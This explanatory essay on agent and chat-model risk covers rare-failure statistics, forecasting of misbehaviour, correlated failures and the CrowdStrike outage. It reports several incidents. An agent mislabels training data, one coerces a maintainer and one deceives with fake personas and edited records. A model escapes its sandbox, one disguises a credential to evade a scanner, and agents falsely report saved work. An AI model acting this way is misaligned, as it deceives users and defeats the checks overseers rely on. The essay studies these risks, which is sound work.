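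Another of their experiments shows that a model's output can have effects outside a conversation even if the model has no tools. The researchers asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator, and told them that the labels would go into a training process. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but it would have trained future models not to refuse requests that the judge considered wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label 74% of the time. The rate fell to 3% when the researchers reversed only the stated consequence. The effect was much smaller in other companies' models, though the cases involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. A training program would use a false label without anyone first having the chance to disagree with it, as a person could in a conversation.

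### What agents have done to real systems

The Indian Express (2026) reports that the agent in the gym booking described earlier used Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permissions to act on a user's behalf. Pursuit of the task is enough to explain why the agent removed a stranger from the waiting list. It didn't need to deceive anyone to do so, and self-preservation played no visible part.

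A second agent on OpenClaw submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Lynch and colleagues describe this as a real-world warning sign. As in the blackmail test, the agent turned on the person who stood in its way, but no one had threatened to shut it down, and it acted in public. Again, the agent was most likely trying to complete its task, here by coercion.

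Some agents have reached real systems because their testers made a mistake. Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Earlier tests at Anthropic were also connected to the internet by accident. The article mentions no threat of shutdown in either case. Most likely, the models were pursuing their tasks and people were wrong about what the models could reach.

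The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) is the most detailed published account of deception by an agent outside a simulation. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that AISI gave to seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

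In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 acts this way in general, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

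AISI says nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and that deception emerged "as a by-product of pursuing the task". The difficulty of the challenge encouraged it, as did a faulty prompt that led the agent in a number of runs to treat the challenge as impossible within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI also reports that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. OpenAI, however, said that the two actions by its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the internet in ways that the test prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

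AISI can't yet say how far the agent treated the people it contacted as part of a fictional exercise. If it did so throughout, the case is weaker evidence that the agent was willing to deceive people, but its messages still reached real people. This problem hardly arises with a chat model, because one that mistakes a real situation for a game produces a bad answer, which its user can recognise as bad.

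A person could still catch the agent's output before it did harm. In a conversation that person is the user, who knows what she asked for, but here it was a volunteer who had never heard of the test and had to notice that a contribution was malicious and that its supporters didn't exist. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

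Among these incidents, deception is well documented only in the AISI runs, where it was a means to an end. None of the incidents shows self-preservation. They therefore support the first premise of the common argument less than its usual wording suggests, though the gym case shows that an agent can do harm without deception or self-preservation.

### The harm that words can do

A chat model can be dangerous when the person reading its output is the one at risk. The comparison so far has overlooked this by assuming that a chat model is nearly harmless because somebody reads its output first. Axios' *How AI can kill you*, from September 2025, describes several cases. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped him explore ways to do it. A mother in Florida has sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following a romantic relationship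 with one of its chatbots. A cognitively impaired 76-year-old man died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him to New York and that he thought was a real woman.

The lawsuits are allegations, and it is hard to establish how much a conversation contributed to a death. Even so, chat models have the worse record if we compare the most serious outcomes so far, because none of the agent incidents described above is known to have killed anyone. The third case also involved deception in the ordinary sense, since a false belief about a chatbot led a man to leave home. The chatbot needed no tools because the man acted himself.

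Chat models could also do harm by persuading people who are not in distress, if they are willing to argue for harmful ends. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost no requests to argue for extreme positions such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them.

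The playbook's remedy does little against this kind of harm. A hospital can take away an agent's right to cancel appointments, but a company that sells a chat model can't take away the model's ability to affect the person reading. It has to change the model's behaviour or limit who uses it, so chat models are harder to contain than agents in this respect.

Agents have the same ability, and they can use it to get around limits on their tools. One scenario by Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional company that was publishing a misleading safety result. Managers told the model to drop the matter, and the software blocked its emails to outsiders. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, offered her support and drafted a message that she posted to researchers at other companies. The concern was legitimate within the story, and the model warned her about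 the risk to her job. But the information left the company even though the block had worked as designed. Stix and colleagues anticipated this problem when they advised operators to plan for future systems that persuade people to grant them more access.

### Objections to the word "rogue"

Much of the press described the incidents of 2026 as AI "going rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objects that the phrase treats software as a person and hides more important issues. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American that people gave these agents the job of finding security flaws and put them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She considers this an old problem in machine learning, in which a system reaches its stated goal by a shortcut its designers didn't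 intend. She worries more about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, instead concludes from the same events that agents' tendency to take routes their operators have not authorised must be hard to remove. Agents did this repeatedly at several companies, though each had billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. He also says that the science is too immature to show whether the tendency is inevitable.

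Mitchell is right about what the evidence shows about motives, since nearly all of it fits a system pursuing the goal it was given. Her explanation fits hacking tests that reach the internet by accident. It fits the AISI runs less well, because the agents were asked to solve a challenge on a simulated network, not to manipulate a volunteer. It doesn't fit the gym case at all, because the user had asked for a place in a fitness class.

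The disagreement affects what people should do about agents. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the testing incidents had different causes but all involved a failure to monitor the agents. Laboratories can correct that, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. But the man who wanted a fitness class had no security team and no reason to think he needed one.

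## What becomes of rare misbehaviour over billions of runs?

Training has made blackmail and similar behaviour much rarer in tests. Whether a developer can reasonably stop worrying about a failure that happens once in a million runs depends on how many runs there will be and on what people do after the first failure.

### One failure or a thousand

Let *p* again be the probability that a run goes wrong and *N* the number of runs. A single run goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all *N* go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

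1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

and the expected number of failures is *Np*. The table gives both for a booking agent that cancels the wrong appointment once in a million runs.

| Runs | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

The chance of at least one harmful response and the expected number of harmful responses are nearly equal when both are small, but the expected number can keep growing after the chance nears its limit of 100%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat the two as roughly equal for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. That would average one harmful response a day, but about 37% of days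 would have none.

For a hospital that occasionally loses an appointment, the expected number of lost appointments is the more useful measure, since ten are about ten times as bad as one. If a single failure could be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one failure matters more. The formula for that chance assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model may fail together because they share a flaw. The expected number of failures is *Np* whether or not they are independent.

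### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer runs the agent 10,000 times in a mock hospital portal and sees no failure. An agent that fails in 3 runs out of 10,000 would still pass this test about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 is roughly 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, the clean result rules out only rates above 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion runs would produce about 300,000 failures. The true rate might also be zero, and the developer can't tell which from this test.

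As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of clean runs. Lowering that limit to one failure in a billion runs would take three billion clean test runs, three times as many as the billion runs in use. At six minutes each, the tests would take all 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform more than a year. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that events no developer saw in testing are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

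The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and small differences can greatly change the results. Angell and colleagues gave 313 openly harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When the models always produced the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 random responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

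They then had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the models being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The *p* for a population of users is therefore an average over requests whose probabilities can differ by a factor of more than 100,000. These were single questions to small models without tools, but an agent that reads web pages and email probably receives inputs that are at least as varied.

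### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

If requests differ this much, a developer can learn more from a test than whether the model passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these differences to forecast failures.

They first estimate a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many responses and counting the bad ones, or by computing how likely the model is to produce a particular bad sentence. The model would almost certainly pass a single test on a query with an elicitation probability of 0.2% or on one with a probability of one in a billion, but the first query is much more likely to cause harm.

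From these probabilities they derive several measures of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries that a model receives. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad response if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each query. If each of 1,000 queries carries a 0.1% risk, the worst-query risk is 0.1% but the aggregate risk is 63%. A developer who searched only for individually dangerous queries would find none.

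The forecast comes from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Among 1,000 test queries, the highest value is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each value *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare each value is. The ten points often lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit a line to them, extend it to, say, the one-in-100,000 query, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

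Suppose the tenth-highest value is one in a million, the highest is one in 10,000, and the line passes through both. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −log *p* by 1.5, so the highest value is about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and about 1.7% among 100,000. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing ordinary queries from the test results and the rarest ones from the line.

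Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives a reason to expect a line. The largest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is nearly straight on such a plot. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that language models should follow this pattern rather than the other two, so the main evidence for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

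In their main test, which concerned misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular piece of information. Forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, so most errors were on the cautious side. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, because with a forecast of 1% the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

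A second test bears more directly on agents. Companies turn a base model into a product by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before any user's request. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, with various personalities, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the work, gives an example in which the model could choose to "create new policies", which counted as seeking power, or to "analyze the existing policies". Other questions tested for self-preservation, such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut the model down. Others tested whether the model was willing to copy its own weights elsewhere.

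Here the forecast was for the worst of up to 90,000 products built on one model. On average it missed the true probability of the misaligned answer by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast is most useful when no system prompt in the test has yet made the model favour the misaligned answer. In those cases the advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The model had no tools, and as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, its choices on a questionnaire might not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

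### Too high or too low

The longest of these forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect their method to work at that scale, since the line has to extend only somewhat further on a logarithmic plot. They could not check this because doing so would require billions of queries.

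Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that one error in the line tends to make forecasts too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that about one query in 1,000 exceeds, but on average the highest score is rarer than that, so the line climbs too steeply. The distribution of this error differs between models only in scale, and placing the points differently can remove the average bias.

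Forecasts that are too low are harder to correct than those that are too high. A straight line underestimates the scores if they rise faster among rare queries than among common ones. The forecast is also too low when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test missed. For example, a hospital might test its booking agent on thousands of ordinary requests, none of which involve two patients with the same name and date of birth. If the agent gets that case wrong, the ordinary requests carry no information about the failure, so fitting the line differently won't correct the forecast.

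Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, and about 60 times too low in one case they chose to illustrate a large error. An offensive word is a mild failure, but these queries came from real people, whereas a model wrote the queries in the original study.

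The shape of the tail is a property of the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made the worst leaks far less likely. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its response. They tested for this and found no such leaks, but no model they trained had more than 8 billion parameters.

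For more common failures, developers can estimate rates more directly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI simulated realistic conversations and had another model grade the last response in each. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation becomes too coarse to measure sufficiently rare events. It therefore can't replace extrapolation for one-in-a-billion events.

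Another approach is to make the rare event more common. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful responses more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. Their estimates match those from brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that better estimates of single events could make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues more precise. Schwarzer and Niekum object that provoking many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. The objection is stronger for agents, because some have reached real systems from test environments that their developers believed were closed.

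### Counts from real use

OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents for five months, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). About 1,000 of the tens of millions of runs triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-level alert, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming.

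If the total was as low as 10 million runs, there was one moderate alert per 10,000 runs, and the rate would be lower without the deliberate tests. There were no alerts at the highest level, but by the rule of three, finding none in 10 million runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3 in 10 million, or 300 in a billion. That limit covers only behaviour that the monitor would recognise, and OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how much it misses.

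UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs described earlier, a rate more than 800 times as high as one in 10,000. The two rates measure different things, and the AISI agents were attempting a hacking challenge rather than everyday coding. The rate depends on the task, so a model has no single *p* that a developer could multiply by all its future runs.

The largest collection of cases from outside the companies comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts about AI misbehaviour that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They used language models to filter 3.4 million posts down to 895 with clear evidence, which described 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They were looking for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit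 of misaligned goals, but they also counted related behaviour such as open disobedience. About three-quarters of the incidents only just met their standard of evidence.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed only the first, looser filter rose by a factor of 1.7, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But an increase in runs could explain much of it. Several companies released new agents during those months, and OpenClaw appeared in November. If agents did five times as much work and failed at the same rate, incidents would rise fivefold.

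We can't calculate a rate from the 698 cases, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. X also attracts programmers and AI enthusiasts, who post the cases they find dramatic, while many people who use agents at work can't publish what they see. A few of the screenshots may be fakes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, but they don't claim to know by how much. Their collection is more useful as evidence that certain kinds of behaviour occur in ordinary use, outside experiments designed to provoke them.

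### Why a long run is riskier than a short one

It makes more sense to count steps than runs, because a run can be a six-minute booking or a week of research. If each step has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one is about 1 in 10,000 in a run of ten steps and almost 5% in a run of 5,000. Agents that work for longer therefore have a higher *p* per run, even if nothing else about them changes.

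In practice other things do change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but when staff began to use this one, it often kept trying. Its steps were not independent chances to misbehave, since each failed attempt led to another.

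In one case, the model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, found one, and published its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so a one-hour test of those models would have made the sandbox look secure.

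In another case, a scanner detected a login credential in the model's code and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces, which the program joined only when it ran, and wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI's controls had mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the chance of failure at each step may increase as a run goes on.

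OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed these failures. Repeating the same short tests more times would probably not have caught them either, because the behaviour took time to develop. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

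### Does scale also protect?

The same arithmetic applies to chat models, which receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues designed their method with those queries in mind, and some of the incidents on X also involved chatbots. A large *N* alone is therefore not a reason to treat agents as a distinct risk. Agents differ because their failures can take effect before anyone reads them and because one request can set off thousands of steps.

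A stronger objection is that the large numbers in this argument hold only if nobody reacts. On average, a one-in-a-million fault would take about 1,000 days to appear at 1,000 runs a day, but only about two and a half hours at 10 million runs a day. Once the developer knows about it, a single correction can reach every copy, whereas a hospital whose thousand clerks all made the same mistake would have to retrain each of them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention an incident at the coding platform Replit that users first reported on X and that forced the company to update its agent.

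If people notice each failure with probability *d*, the expected number of failures up to and including the first one noticed is 1/*d*, however many runs there are in a day. If people notice half of them, that is two failures. More failures occur while the developer works on a correction, and this number does grow with scale. At ten failures a day, a week's work would add 70. The total of 72 is far below the 1,000 that the table gives for a billion runs, and the fault causes no further harm after a successful correction.

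For ordinary faults this reply is convincing, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports it. It also explains why limited release is worthwhile, since monitoring a small number of runs can expose a fault while there are still few failures per day. However, the reply holds only if people notice the early failures and can repair them.

Most of the harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found was minor or reversible, largely because agents still work mainly with code, which programmers back up. But when a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Both may have been errors rather than misalignment, but updating the agent would not bring back the photographs or the money.

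Published information can't be recalled. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised submission to the contest, but other entrants had already seen the method, and a series of later records built on it. In that case, the leak only helped people train a small model faster. If the worst possible failure is bad enough, the chance of at least one failure is what matters, and a quick correction afterwards does not reduce it.

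Concealment undermines the reply by lowering *d*. If people notice only one failure in 1,000, they should expect about 1,000 failures before they have any reason to look for a fault. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to hide what it was doing, and in five the deception could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. But the catalogue includes only cases that somebody discovered, so it can't show how often concealment succeeds.

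Even simple deceptions can delay the discovery of misbehaviour. In one case from X, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 said it had saved a user's files and confirmed this when asked to check, but it had never written them to disk, and the data was lost. In another, the chatbot Grok spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for a user's proposed edits, and the user lost time waiting for a review that did not exist. A booking agent that hid a wrong cancellation for months could repeat the error in thousands of other runs before anyone knew to correct it.

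## Why might many agents fail at the same time?

A flaw shared by many booking agents can make many of them fail on the same morning instead of at different times over the year, even though the expected number of failures, *Np*, stays the same. How often this happens depends on how strongly the failures are correlated.

### How separate products come to share a fault

Many agents might fail at the same time because they share components. Suppose two hospitals buy booking agents from competing vendors. If both vendors built on the same base model, both agents inherit any flaw from its training. When the developer releases a new version of the model, both agents may change on the same day, although neither hospital has touched its software. If the vendors also use the same calendar tool, a time zone error in that tool would give patients at both hospitals the wrong appointment time. *Agentic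 AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adds other shared causes, such as common prompt templates and software packages "poisoned" with an attacker's malicious code.

Agents with different base models can still fail together, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Buyers may also be unable to tell that two models are connected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice tests. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, yet the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

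### The same average with larger extremes

Let each of *N* agents fail on a given day with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if one agent's failure tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always fail together. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Each agent then contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*). Adding these up gives the variance of the total number of failures:

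*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

The table applies this to 1,000 agents that each fail on 1% of days. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from the average.

| Correlation between two agents | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a weak correlation between agents' failures matters because a large deployment has so many pairs of agents. Adding more agents doesn't remove this effect. If each agent has a 1% chance of failing and failures are independent, the share of agents that fail gets closer to 1% as their number grows. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, the standard deviation of that share never falls below about 3 percentage points.

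Very different patterns of failure can have the same average, correlation and standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.1, about 109 agents could fail on one day in eleven and none on the other days. Or about nine could fail on an ordinary day, and all 1,000 could fail together roughly once every 2.7 years. Hospitals that had prepared for 150 lost appointments in a day could handle the first pattern, but would be overwhelmed on the day all 1,000 agents failed.

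Correlation also makes a day without any failure more likely, which the usual warnings leave out. If the agents fail independently, practically every day has at least one failure, but in the first of the two patterns only 9% of days do. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, a given failure rate is therefore less dangerous if failures are correlated. Correlation makes things worse when harm grows faster than the number of failures, for example when neighbouring hospitals can no longer take each other's patients.

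Correlated errors also make backups less effective. Suppose a second agent checks each booking, and each agent gets 1% of bookings wrong. If their errors are independent, both fail on one booking in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability that both fail is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each agent's error rate. A correlation of 0.1 therefore makes a double failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent.

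### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models using two public collections of test results, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. Among the 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

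Two models can give the same wrong answer without sharing a flaw, because some wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter measure of agreement, which uses all the other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is and counts only the agreement beyond what this would explain.

The average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that all the models in one pool were wrong on the same 3.3% of questions. A standard formula from finance, which assumes that a single hidden factor links all the models, predicts only 0.11% from the pool's average pairwise correlation of 0.46. The gap remained when the pool had just one model from each provider. The paper says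 this 30-fold gap is overstated because of how it calculated the correlation, and the gap was sixfold on a harder test. Faulty answer keys may also explain some of the questions that every model got wrong.

*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) found more variety in models' errors when four models translated texts from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of 150 passages that at least one model got seriously wrong, 132 had a serious error from only one model, and none had one from all four. The study judged fewer than half of the translations of these passages, so it may have missed some shared errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172 of them. If their errors were independent, the models would have to be wrong almost half the time to produce that many shared errors.

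The tasks explain part of the difference. A translation can be wrong in many ways, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Approving or refusing requests is more like answering yes-or-no questions, so an agent that does this is more likely to make the same errors as a competitor's agent. However, none of these studies measured agents' actions.

### Harm without a breakdown

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

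In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a single vendor, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. If both buy the ranking, the second firm has to take the next name on the list, and any mistake in the list affects both hires. A human evaluator would assess the remaining candidates afresh and might spot a good one whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

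Kleinberg and Raghavan studied two firms that each choose between an algorithm and human evaluators to rank job candidates. They proved that, under two conditions on ranking errors, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the humans that both firms would choose to use, even though their two hires together would be better if neither used it. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is still better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The other is that a firm choosing second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. The theorem concerns an algorithm with a limited advantage, since a perfect ranking used by both firms would give the best possible result. It also assumes that human evaluators make independent mistakes, which favors the recruiters because they may share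 the same prejudices.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss from monoculture in a related model of hiring and concludes that it doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But a small total loss can fall on the same people each time. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of this is error, because 20 perfect recruiters filling the same job would all choose the same quarter of applicants and leave out the other 75%. The worry is that every model will underrate a qualified person for the same bad reason. Similarly, a patient whose unusual records lead one hospital's agent to refuse her a booking might be refused by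 every other hospital's agent too.

### A model from financial regulation

Nagaraj, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and Lee, of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, apply the mathematics of bank loans to a "fleet" of agents that share a base model. A bank with many loans can absorb scattered defaults, but a recession hits many borrowers at once. Their monograph, dated August 2026, is preliminary and gives only their own views.

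The harm from each agent has two parts in their model. One is an ordinary error that is independent of the other agents. The other is a common shock, such as a bad model update, which occurs with probability *s* and costs an average of *M* per agent. They measure the danger by *expected shortfall*, the average harm in the worst periods. If *τ* is 0.95, these are the worst 5%. They prove that as the fleet grows, expected shortfall per agent approaches

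*Ms*/(1 − *τ*) + *μ*,

where *μ* is the average cost of ordinary errors and *s* is no larger than 1 − *τ*. In one example, the shock costs one unit per agent and occurs in 3% of periods, and ordinary errors cost 0.15 units. The average harm over all periods is 0.18 units. The shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst periods, so harm in those periods averages 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 units, however large the fleet is. Without the shock, a large fleet would have almost no bad periods, and the figure would be close to 0.15.

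The proof shows that adding more agents can't dilute a common shock. Nagaraj and Lee assume that a shared base model produces such shocks, and they also assume the shocks' size and frequency. They say that all their numbers are illustrative, and that estimating the real ones is largely an unsolved problem because a company may have seen only one fleet-wide failure, or none. Their simulations match the formulas closely, but this only confirms that the algebra is right.

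A similar caution applies to the monograph's most striking claim, that monitoring can't reduce the common part of irreversible harm. The model assumes that review always comes too late to stop an irreversible action, so the only ways to reduce the common part are to take the dangerous ability away from agents or to expose fewer of them to the shared cause. A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect, like the one on Anthropic's internal platform, doesn't fit that assumption, at least when it works. The monograph also covers agents that influence one another, which can create common failures even when every agent has a different base model.

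It also identifies attackers as a reason to expect shocks. If finding a flaw in a base model takes the same effort however many agents use the model, but the reward grows with their number, then the most widely used model is the most attractive target. An attacker can also choose the moment when a failure would do the most damage, so even a good estimate of how often accidents happen could understate the risk.

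### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest recent case of one faulty component failing everywhere was a software update that involved no AI agents. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the security company released a routine update to its software for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update contained a mismatch between 20 and 21 input fields, which The Independent describes as a single undetected error. The mismatch made the program access memory outside its permitted range. Because the program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program should have caught the fault, but it had a flaw of its own.

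CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports, but many belonged to organisations such as hospitals and airlines. A component's small market share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that little depends on it.

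Such a crash was very rare for any one computer. A hospital that looked only at its own record would have had no reason to expect one, let alone one that hit other hospitals on the same morning.

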